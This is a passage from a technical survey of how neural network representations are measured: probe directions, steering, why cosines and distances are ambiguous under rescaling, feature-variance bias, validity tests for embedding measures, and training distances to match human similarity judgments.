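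With enough data, LDA and logistic regression give the same direction when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance. The difference of means also gives this direction if that covariance is spherical, meaning that the variance is equal in every direction. Real representations rarely meet these conditions. They also have thousands of coordinates, and there are often only a few hundred examples, too few for Σ to have an inverse. Sadeghi and Becker handle this by adding a constant to each variance in Σ before inverting it. A very large constant makes LDA give the same direction as the difference of means, and they had to scale the constant separately for each model because the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and several thousand in a Gemma model.

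In practice, the methods often find similar directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the directions for compassion from logistic regression and the difference of means had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

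The difference of means tends to give a more stable direction than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the data in half, found a direction in each half and compared the two. For English text and last-token vectors in one small model, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. For Yoruba, it was only 0.11 and −0.02 respectively, so neither method found a reliable direction.

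The example of (1,0) and (1,−1) also explains why the best direction for detecting a property may not be the best for changing it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter, the direction along which the concept is easiest to read, and the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which the representation moves when the concept changes. The averages of the two groups differ by (4,0), so pushing a representation along (1,−1) would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the property. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering works better with directions closer to the difference of means.

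Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish mathematically between vectors added to representations and probes that read them. If one axis of the space is stretched fivefold, an added vector must grow fivefold along that axis to have the same effect, while a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to a fifth to give the same score. The adjusted probe gives the same scores even though the stretch changes distances, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for using directions. However, the cosine similarity between two directions changes with the stretch, just as distances do.

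### Objections to probes, and tests that address them

A probe trained on enough examples may learn the task itself rather than read off something the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they used a control task that assigns a random label to every word in the vocabulary, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

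A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The more complex probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the probe's control score to 80.6% but barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Results like these are one reason researchers who look for directions prefer simple probes.

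*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike any natural language task because the best possible way to solve them is pure memorisation. Researchers have since designed controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning, when transplanted, would let a model solve a problem. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

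Even without any memorising, a good score may reflect only what was obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing it with a floor, which is the score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score achievable from the whole input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, a network learned to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this drop didn't indicate a worse representation. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, up from 78%. Garg also rechecked four well-known probing studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explained some of their results but not others.

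Another objection is that a network may contain information it never uses, as with the image models whose final layer held a count that did not influence the answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's success as an upper bound on the information a model could use. To show that a model does use the information, researchers have to intervene, such as by removing the information. If this makes the model worse at a task that needs it, the model was probably using it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) erased most of the information about whether a word is singular or plural by removing a small linear part of the representation. For at least one concept, changing such a part also gave precise control over the word the model produced.

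Interventions need their own controls, because a hard enough push in any direction will change what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker compared each direction with a random one that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In one experiment, they pushed models towards "unknown" during factual questions. "I don't know" became 18 to 44 percentage points more common on questions where the models had seldom repeated their wrong answers when asked again, but only 2 to 5 points more common where they had kept giving the same wrong answer. The direction clearly influences behaviour, but it has little effect on confident errors, where admitting ignorance would be most useful.

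A direction may also reflect a quirk of the dataset. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one widely used collection all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts usually paired with them mostly don't. A classifier using only the final punctuation could separate the two almost perfectly. Stripping the punctuation fixed that problem, but nobody can list every such quirk in advance.

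The usual safeguard is a transfer test, in which researchers find a direction on one dataset and try it on others with different topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as which country a city is in, then tested them on translations and comparisons of numbers. They also added negated statements to the training data. "Paris" and "France" go together whether the sentence says that Paris is in France or that it is not, so a probe that relied on the association would get one of the two wrong. (How well truth directions pass such tests is a dispute in its own right.)

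Transfer doesn't guarantee that there is only one direction. Llorente-Saguer took vectors from the same layer in two ways, using either the last token or the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt. Both gave directions that detected harmful requests well, but the two were about 73° apart. Because the direction depends on how the vectors are taken, this result counts against speaking of "the" harm direction in a model, though it matters little to someone who only wants a working detector.

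In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) combined several of these checks. They computed a morality direction from 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 of bad ones, then confirmed that it tracked human ratings of 464 other scenarios but not the size of animals or the wetness of weather. When they reversed the models' position along the direction, the models' moral ratings agreed less with people's. Size and wetness have nothing to do with value, so these checks could not show whether the direction also responds to other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar. The researchers had to test that separately.

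## The view that a distance shows nothing until it is validated

Sceptics object to treating a distance as evidence about harm, honesty or any other difference people care about before someone has tested it for that purpose. They give three reasons. Two networks can behave identically and still have different internal distances. A network may rely on a property that takes up very little of its representation space. And the distance between two texts reflects every difference between them, not just the property of interest.

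### Identical predictions, different distances

Recommender systems are the simplest case in which behaviour fails to determine distance. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorisation, a method that gives every user and every item, such as a film, a vector. The user's predicted interest in the item is the dot product of the two vectors:

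score = u₁b₁ + u₂b₂ + … + uₖbₖ

As with Park and colleagues' word vectors, we can triple the first coordinate of every item vector and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by three without changing any prediction. The cosine between two items does change, because it uses only item vectors, so nothing cancels the tripling.

| Change to the item vectors | Two items | One user | Predicted scores | Cosine between items | Distance between items |
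|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1) and (1,−1) | (2,1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| First axis tripled | (3,1) and (3,−1) | (2/3,1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Second axis tripled | (1,3) and (1,−3) | (2,1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 | 6 |

All three rows describe the same recommender, since each user's scores are the same in all three. But the two films look unrelated in the first row, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third.

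In matrix form, let X be the table of which user chose which item. The user vectors are the rows of XA and the item vectors are the rows of B. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal,

(XAD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XADD⁻¹Bᵀ = XABᵀ

so the predictions do not depend on D. The dot products among the items change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ, and the cosines change with them.

Whether training settles on one particular stretch depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions. One penalises the product of the two factors:

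‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The other penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the product penalty, D cancels everywhere, so the objective is the same for every stretch, including the one that training happens to reach.

Penalising the user and item coordinates separately determines the scaling of each axis. Suppose that on one axis the squared user coordinates sum to 16 and the squared item coordinates sum to 1, for a total of 17. Doubling the item coordinates and halving the user coordinates gives 4 + 4 = 8, and any other scaling of that axis gives a larger total. Training therefore ends where the two sums are equal. The penalties don't determine the rotation of the whole space, but rotation doesn't change cosines.

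The product penalty is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training, and it has given better predictions on held-out data than separate penalties. But if a model has as many coordinates as items, the product penalty permits a stretch that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable stretches of one trained model gave very different item similarities, and training with separate penalties gave another set of similarities. Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but it is still unknown whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

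Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had made the same argument about word vectors and measured how much the vectors' agreement with human ratings depends on how each axis is stretched. Cosines from word2vec, a set of word vectors, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's similarity ratings on one standard test. Choosing the best stretch for each of the 300 axes raised the correlation to 0.80, and on a harder test from 0.44 to 0.58. The researchers chose the stretches using the test pairs themselves, so the gain would probably be smaller on new pairs. They also tried random stretches of GloVe, another set of word vectors, and the original vectors scored near the top of the range. Training had evidently found a better stretch than a random choice would usually give, although its objective allowed any of them.

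### Which models have this freedom

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. Many embedding models keep every vector at length 1 throughout training, so they can never reach the stretched versions, which would have vectors of other lengths. For vectors of length 1, cosine and Euclidean distance also rank all neighbours identically, because 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance.

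The proof has a gap, because rescaling the axes can change the cosine between two items without changing their lengths. The items (1,1) and (1,−1) both have a squared length of 2. Multiplying the first axis by √1.8 and the second by √0.2 keeps both squared lengths at 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.8. A third item at (√2,0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would change. In embeddings with many thousands of items in varied positions, no such rescaling preserves every length, so Bouhsine's conclusion holds in practice.

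The reply applies to models trained by comparing vectors of fixed length. Bouhsine's examples are CLIP, which matches images with captions; SimCLR, which learns from altered copies of images; several face recognition systems; and sentence-transformers, a family of text embedders. The reply doesn't apply to recommenders trained on plain dot products. It also doesn't apply to models whose users divide each vector by its length only after training, because the stretch has already altered the directions by then. Bouhsine also concedes that in deep networks several standard training techniques each select a stretch at each layer, and that their overall effect is opaque.

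Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument from recommenders to any representation h that a network passes directly to a linear layer with weights W. For every invertible matrix D,

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

so the network's output stays the same while D stretches, shears or rotates the space. Cain inserted such a map into a small network that recognises handwritten digits and cancelled it in the next layer. The network classified every image as before, but the cosines between images moved by 0.13 on average. Each image's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average overlap of 0.72, counting shared neighbours as a fraction of all those on either list. That corresponds to about 1.6 changed neighbours in ten. (Cain's figure of 28% is a share of the two lists combined.) In a network for colour photographs, a map that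 stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour.

One way to remove the ambiguity is whitening, which rescales the space until the representations have a variance of 1 in every direction. This makes the cosines unique, but it is a convention. In the digit network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the least variable direction about 49 times as much as the most variable one, whether that direction carries meaning or noise. (For one purpose a related measure has evidence behind it: a cosine weighted by the data's covariance predicts how well truth probes transfer to new datasets.)

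Cain's result applies to the last layer of a language model, the layer in Park and colleagues' example, but not to the residual stream, from which researchers usually take a language model's representations. In many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each layer begins with RMSNorm, a step that divides the vector by its size. If we stretched one axis, that size would grow by a different factor for each input, and no fixed weights in the next layer could undo the change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to rotate the residual stream without changing the output, after merging the normalisation step's learned weights into neighbouring layers. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if those weights stay in place, the only rotations and reflections that leave the output unchanged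 are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. All of these rotations and reflections preserve distances and cosines.

A trained transformer's internal distances are therefore better defined than a recommender's. The sceptic can still point out that a different network might compute the same function with different distances, and that no single stretch would turn one set of distances into the other. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every best-fitting solution for networks with two linear layers. The hidden layer has to preserve only the information that the output layer needs, so its vectors can have almost any similarity structure. In one example, the network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers found weights for which the items' hidden vectors formed the outline of an elephant.

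They also adjusted a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits until its hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the training images stayed the same. A simpler way to change the distances between inputs without affecting the output is to add hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

But Braun and colleagues identified conditions that rule out such arbitrary distances. In their linear networks, the table of similarities is unique if all the weights together are as small as possible, or if the hidden vectors and output weights together are. Networks that tolerate small random errors in their weights must meet the second condition. Tolerating noisy inputs or performing well on new data does not restrict the table in this way. Since common training methods tend to favour small weights, real networks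 are unlikely to have distances as arbitrary as those in the elephant example. However, the two conditions generally give different tables for the same function, so two networks that behave identically can still differ in which inputs they represent as similar, even if each meets one of the conditions. The sceptics are right that behaviour alone does not determine distances, but it would be wrong to conclude that the distances in trained networks are accidental.

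### How much space a feature takes up

Even when training does fix the distances, a property that matters may have little effect on them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to classify lists of 32 ones and zeros by two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The features were independent and equally important to the task, and the networks learned both perfectly.

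The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They predicted each representation from the value of the feature alone and computed

R² = 1 − (variance the prediction misses) / (total variance)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

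A rough calculation shows how this affects distances. Suppose the total variance is 100, with 50 from the easy feature, 5 from the hard feature and 45 from everything else, and each feature is present in half the inputs. Two inputs that agree on both features have an average squared distance of 2 × 45 = 90. A difference in a feature adds four times that feature's variance, so the average is 110 for inputs that differ only in the hard feature and 290 for inputs that differ only in the easy one. Someone who looked only at distances would probably notice the easy feature and miss the hard one.

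The network did use the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by steering the network along each feature's difference of means. Pushing along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the other unchanged, unless the push was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller push, as one would expect if its two groups lie closer together.

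RSA, which compares networks by the distances between their internal representations, gives misleading results in this setting. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. Two networks that each computed a pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results. If this happens in larger models, a high RSA score between a model and people could mean that they share the most prominent distinctions, such as animal versus vehicle, but be little evidence that they share subtler ones.

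One reason the easy feature accounts for more of the variance than the hard one is that networks learn it earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that networks can compute a hard feature in more ways. To detect "X or Y but not both", a network can combine "X or Y" with "not both", or combine "X without Y" with "Y without X". These methods have different intermediate steps, which spread the variance due to the hard feature's inputs over patterns that a measurement of the feature itself will miss. When the researchers trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared.

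Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Some of this is arithmetic, because a feature present in 10% of cases has 36% of the variance of one present in 50%, even if the gap between the group averages is the same. This part of the effect does not bring pairs that differ in the feature any closer together. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that rarity also matters because a network gets more practice on common features and so learns them sooner.

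The preference for easy features has exceptions. In ResNets, a common type of image network, an object's shape took up more space than its colour when each image contained a single object, although the networks learned colour faster. With three objects in the image, colour and texture took up more space than shape. In the number-list task, the hard feature took up slightly more space than the easy one under certain combinations of training methods. The direction of the bias depends on the architecture and the task, so one can't simply correct for a known bias.

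These were small networks with artificial tasks, and the researchers made the two features equally important. In ordinary models, the features that take up more space may more often be the ones that matter more. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues of networks trained on photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions, though complex features still played a part. The space a feature takes up can also affect later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on existing representations, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one if both predicted the answer equally and very well. Distance may therefore be a fair guide to what a later system will rely on, while still being a poor guide to what the first network can tell apart.

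Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, to illustrate that distances between a system's representations can be completely unrelated to what it computes. A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 needs only a secret number, here 101. It encrypts 0 or 1 by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. It decrypts the result by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd.

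One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 2 + 4,040 = 4,043. An encryption of 0 is 0 + 8 + 707 = 715. The codes 714 and 4,043 stand for the same value although they are far apart, and 715 stands for a different value although it is next to 714. Anyone can calculate with these codes. The sum 714 + 715 = 1,429 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101, which is odd and so decrypts to 1, the sum of 1 and 0. The product 714 × 715 leaves a remainder of 56, which is even and so decrypts to 0, the product of 1 and 0.

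A system could in principle judge every request correctly by computing on encrypted data, although the distances between its codes would mean nothing to someone without the key. No ordinary network works like this, and such computation is generally too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that efficiency may be one of the pressures that lead networks towards simpler representations. The example refutes only the claim that if a system reliably draws a distinction, its distances must reflect it.

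### Separating the target from everything else

Li and colleagues' argument applies even to a model that represents the target perfectly, as in the example of the backups. It holds for cosine similarity as well as Euclidean distance. Let c be the part of a text's vector that carries the target, such as the novelty of a scientific paper, and z the part that carries nuisance features such as topic, style and length. Then

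cos(i, j) = (cᵢ·cⱼ + zᵢ·zⱼ) / (√(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) × √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²))

An essay's vector might have a target part of 1 or −1, which encodes its conclusion, and a nuisance part of length 3, which encodes its topic. Two essays that argue for opposite conclusions on the same topic then have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two that argue for the same conclusion on unrelated topics, with nuisance parts at a right angle, have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. The cosine mostly measures the topic, even though the vector also encodes the conclusion.

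Even with the nuisance part removed, someone would still have to show that the cosine, the Euclidean distance or some other function of c corresponds to what people mean by novelty. Li and colleagues also prove that learning without labels cannot identify which coordinate carries the target, since rotating the space leaves the probability of the data unchanged. This is a reason to distrust individual coordinates, but rotations preserve distances, so Li and colleagues' case against distances depends on the mixing of target and nuisance.

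Li and colleagues argue that a high correlation with human labels is not enough to validate a measure, because a nuisance feature can produce the whole correlation. For example, a toxicity score may agree with human raters because both wrongly flag African American English as toxic. They also argue against relying on larger models to solve the problem, because a better encoder preserves more of everything, including the nuisance features. That is true, but a larger model might also give the target a greater share of the space, and we can only find out by measuring.

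### A protocol for testing a distance

Li and colleagues propose a procedure adapted from psychological testing. Researchers first define the target and list the nuisance features that could be mistaken for it. They then collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the target, and ask experts whether the measure ranks these texts sensibly and which cues seem to drive its rankings.

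They then try to reduce the nuisance features by keeping only the relevant passages, replacing names with placeholders, or removing the directions that predict topic. They can also use counterfactual neutralisation, in which a language model rewrites each text to remove the target while keeping the topic. The measure is the original's score minus the rewritten version's, so whatever the two share cancels out.

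Finally, the researchers test the measure. They check that its scores barely change under harmless variations, such as switching to a similar embedding model, and that they agree with an independent measure of the same target. If possible, they also check whether the scores separate the high and low examples and predict later outcomes. Li and colleagues put most weight on discriminant validity, meaning that the measure is distinct from the nuisance features, and incremental validity, meaning that it adds something to them. The discriminant test tries to predict the measure Ĉ from the nuisance features Z:

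Ĉ = α + Σ γₖZₖ + ε

If topic and style predict Ĉ almost perfectly, Ĉ may be little more than a relabelled measure of topic and style. The incremental test needs a separate human label L for the target. It compares a prediction from the nuisance features alone with one that also uses the measure:

L = α + Σ δₖZₖ + u

L = α + βĈ + Σ δₖZₖ + u

For example, a filter might score requests by how close they are to known harmful ones. Its scores could match human judgments of harm only because most of the known examples concern weapons and drugs. If topic alone predicts the human labels with an AUROC of 0.90, and adding closeness leaves the AUROC at 0.90, then closeness adds nothing to the prediction, even if it predicts the labels well by itself. If auditors suspect that wording explains the match, they can hold it fixed with matched pairs instead of adjusting for it statistically.

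Li and colleagues tried these tests on a collection of online comments that people had labelled for emotion. They measured gratitude with a probability computed from sentence embeddings. The measure was fairly stable, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.97 across eight variants of the method. The discriminant test looked worse because topic explained 78% of the variation in the measure, although length and style explained only 2%. Even so, the measure passed the incremental test. The nuisance features alone predicted the human labels with an AUROC of 0.966, and adding the measure raised this to 0.983, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.4% to 1.7%.

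The 78% probably makes the measure look worse than it is. The topic features came from word counts, and people usually express gratitude with the word "thanks", so the test treats some of the vocabulary of gratitude as nuisance. A measure of harm would face the same difficulty, because harmful requests really are more common on some topics. The incremental test is therefore more informative, provided that the human labels don't share the measure's errors. The gratitude measure did err in a worrying way, giving a high score to an insult that contained "thank you".

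Few researchers run such tests. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose computational measures of social concepts. Eleven reported solid evidence of reliability, often agreement between human annotators. Only one fully showed agreement with an independent measure. None fully showed discriminant validity, though 11 offered partial evidence of it. The sample is small, the grading is coarse, and no second person graded the papers independently, so the results are better evidence that the gap is common than of its exact size.

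Distances sometimes match human judgments when researchers test them. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosines from six text embedders, including some of the sentence-transformers that Bouhsine defends, with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. All six ordered the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 in one embedder and 0.19 in another. A filter that accepted every pair with a cosine above 0.8 would have accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one embedder and 84.5% with another, while people rated 24.5% of all the pairs that highly.

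Tacheny corrected the values by fitting, for each embedder, an increasing function from cosine to human rating. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between score and rating, which had been as large as 0.36, fell to 0.04 or less for every embedder. But on two other collections, where people followed different instructions and rated how related the sentences were, the gap was between 0.06 and 0.14. For three of the six embedders, the corrected scores were farther from those ratings than the raw cosines were.

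Validating a distance against one human judgment therefore does not validate it for even a closely related one, and harmfulness is much further from general similarity than relatedness is. Correcting the scores with an increasing function also cannot reverse the order of two pairs, so if an embedder places an instruction closer to its reversal than to its paraphrase, the corrected scores will do the same.

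## The view that distances can be trained to follow human judgment

Changing the space itself, rather than correcting the scores, can reverse which of two pairs is closer, as stretching the meaning axis did for the backups. When distances do not follow the differences people care about, researchers who take this constructive view ask people which items are alike and train the distances to match. They reweight an existing space, retrain the network, or let the measure of similarity vary with the context.

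### Reweighting an existing space

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths described the simplest version in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017). They kept a network's features fixed and learned one weight per feature, choosing the weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings:

similarity(i, j) = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Suppose a network describes each photograph by two numbers, one for green texture and one for being an animal. A lizard is at (3,1), a leaf at (3,0) and a dog at (0,1). To calculate the similarity of two photographs, we multiply their numbers for each feature, multiply each product by that feature's weight, and add the results. If both weights are 1, the lizard's similarity is 9 to the leaf and 1 to the dog. If the weights are 0.1 for texture and 2 for being an animal, it is 0.9 to the leaf and 2 to the dog.

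Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, learned a more general transformation from the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. It multiplies each representation by a matrix W and adds an offset, so it can combine features as well as stretch them. They converted the similarities S within a trio into the probability that a and b are the closest pair:

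P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If a person leaves out the leaf, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability for the lizard and the dog. In the example, the new weights raise that probability from about 0.0003 to 0.68, which lowers the penalty from 8.0 to 0.38. Training adjusts the transformation to minimize the average penalty.

Training on human judgments can damage distances that those judgments don't cover. The THINGS trios are random, so people mostly sort them by broad category, and their choices give little information about how far apart two breeds of dog should be. When the researchers penalised only large entries in W, 12.2% of 50,000 test images kept their nearest neighbour, and the network got worse at learning new categories from a few examples. Penalising W for departing from a uniform scaling of the space instead raised the share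 to 73.7%, and adding a penalty for disturbing local similarities raised it to 76.3%. The version with both penalties learned better from a few examples than the original network, and it agreed with people only slightly less than the unconstrained version.

### AligNet: retraining on a teacher's judgments

Retraining a network can restore distinctions it has discarded, which a linear transformation cannot do, but retraining needs more data than people have supplied. The THINGS dataset has only one photograph of each object, and networks trained directly on its human choices overfit. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a teacher model on the human choices and used it to label far more images, producing a dataset called AligNet.

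The teacher was SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, plus a learned linear transformation. A single choice does not show how divided people would be over a trio, so the researchers first fitted a statistical model to all the choices to estimate how likely people were to choose each image. They then trained the transformation to match these probabilities. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the limit of about 67% set by human disagreement.

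Next, the researchers used the teacher's representations to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They made 10 million trios, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labelled each trio by assigning a probability to each of the three possible pairs.

Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

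KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The penalty is zero only when the student's probabilities are identical to the teacher's. If the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.18. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their starting values.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Coarse trios showed three different categories, fine trios showed three images from one category, and class-boundary trios showed two images from one category and one from another. An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), gives the scores of seven students:

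| Kind of trio | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

(The journal article gives the best class-boundary score as 93.24%. The detailed results give 94.24%, which fits the improvement the article reports.)

The students exceed the human figure on two kinds of trio because the two scores are calculated differently. Five people judged each trio. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, while a student's score compares it with the majority of all five. A majority is less erratic than an individual. Suppose only two answers are plausible and each person independently gives the more popular one 70% of the time. One person then matches the majority of four others about 61% of the time,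 if a coin toss settles ties. A model that always gives the popular answer matches the majority of five about 84% of the time. The students' scores therefore do not show that they judge similarity better than people do, and a model could score above 61.9%.

To see how much of the improvement came from the human judgments, the researchers also trained students on a teacher without the human-fitted transformation. These students scored 49.4–58.8% on coarse trios, so the human data added between 8 and 19 percentage points, depending on the student. But the students' better performance at recognising new categories from a single example came mostly from learning from a teacher, with or without the transformation, and the human data made only a small but consistent difference.

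Whether reweighting would have been enough depends on the network. A linear transformation raised the SigLIP student's score on coarse trios from 46.9% to 68.2%, close to the 68.5% reached by retraining. For a medium-sized image classifier, the transformation reached 41.0%, compared with 67.7% for retraining. The SigLIP student evidently already contained the human distinctions but with too little weight, whereas the classifier did not have them in a form that a linear transformation could use.

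Another experiment comes closer to testing the conflict between content and surface form. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two student networks, one taught by the human-trained teacher and the other by the unmodified teacher. They chose the 200 pairs of same-category images on which the students disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the first student's similarities and at −0.12 with the second's. The second student seemed to separate images by style, such as colour versus black and white. Training on human judgments can thus make a network give surface features less weight, at least in photographs.

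### Letting similarity depend on context

AligNet still gives any two images one fixed similarity, although people's judgments change with what they are comparing the images for. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, made the similarity of two images depend on a third image, the context c:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two images' representations after a learned transformation and scaling to length 1. A small network takes the context image as input and outputs the matrix A_c, which sets how much each direction counts.

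One of their trios shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without a context, their model leaves out the dog, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as context, it leaves out the canoe, as people do. To see how this can happen, suppose the first coordinate stands for animals and the second for vehicles, and take invented positions of (1,0) for the dog, (0,1) for the canoe and (0.6,0.8) for the cart. The cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe. If the deer makes the animal coordinate count four times as much, the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 2.4 and its similarity to the canoe stays at 0.8.

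The researchers tested six networks, three of which had AligNet training. Context raised agreement with people by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over a fixed transformation trained on the same data. The 15% in their abstract is a relative gain. For the AligNet version of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, agreement was 57.7% with no further training, 59.8% with the fixed transformation and 68.7% with context.

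The gain is hard to interpret because nobody judged these trios directly. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with one image the person had not picked, and treated the unpicked image as the odd one out because the person had found it less similar to the context. A model could therefore do well by comparing each image with the context separately, without learning how context changes the similarity between the other two. The formula allows this because, if A_c measures only how far each image lies along the context's own direction, the two images most like the context get the highest score.

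The approach suggests how to get different distances from one space for different purposes. A context meaning "compare these by danger" could stretch the relevant direction and shrink the rest, which would bring this view close to the view that values lie along directions. Born and colleagues used only images as contexts, so they did not test such an instruction.

### Training distances on moral labels

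In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used moral categories to train distances between texts. The categories came from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. They used 35,108 tweets that several people had labelled with these categories or as non-moral.

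They used contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a text with vector h and a matching text with vector h⁺, the basic penalty is

−log [ exp(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(h, hⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the match and the other texts in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences in cosine. For example, when τ = 0.1 and the batch has a match with a cosine of 0.6 and one other text with a cosine of 0.5, the penalty is 0.31. Lowering the other text's cosine to 0.2 reduces the penalty to 0.02.

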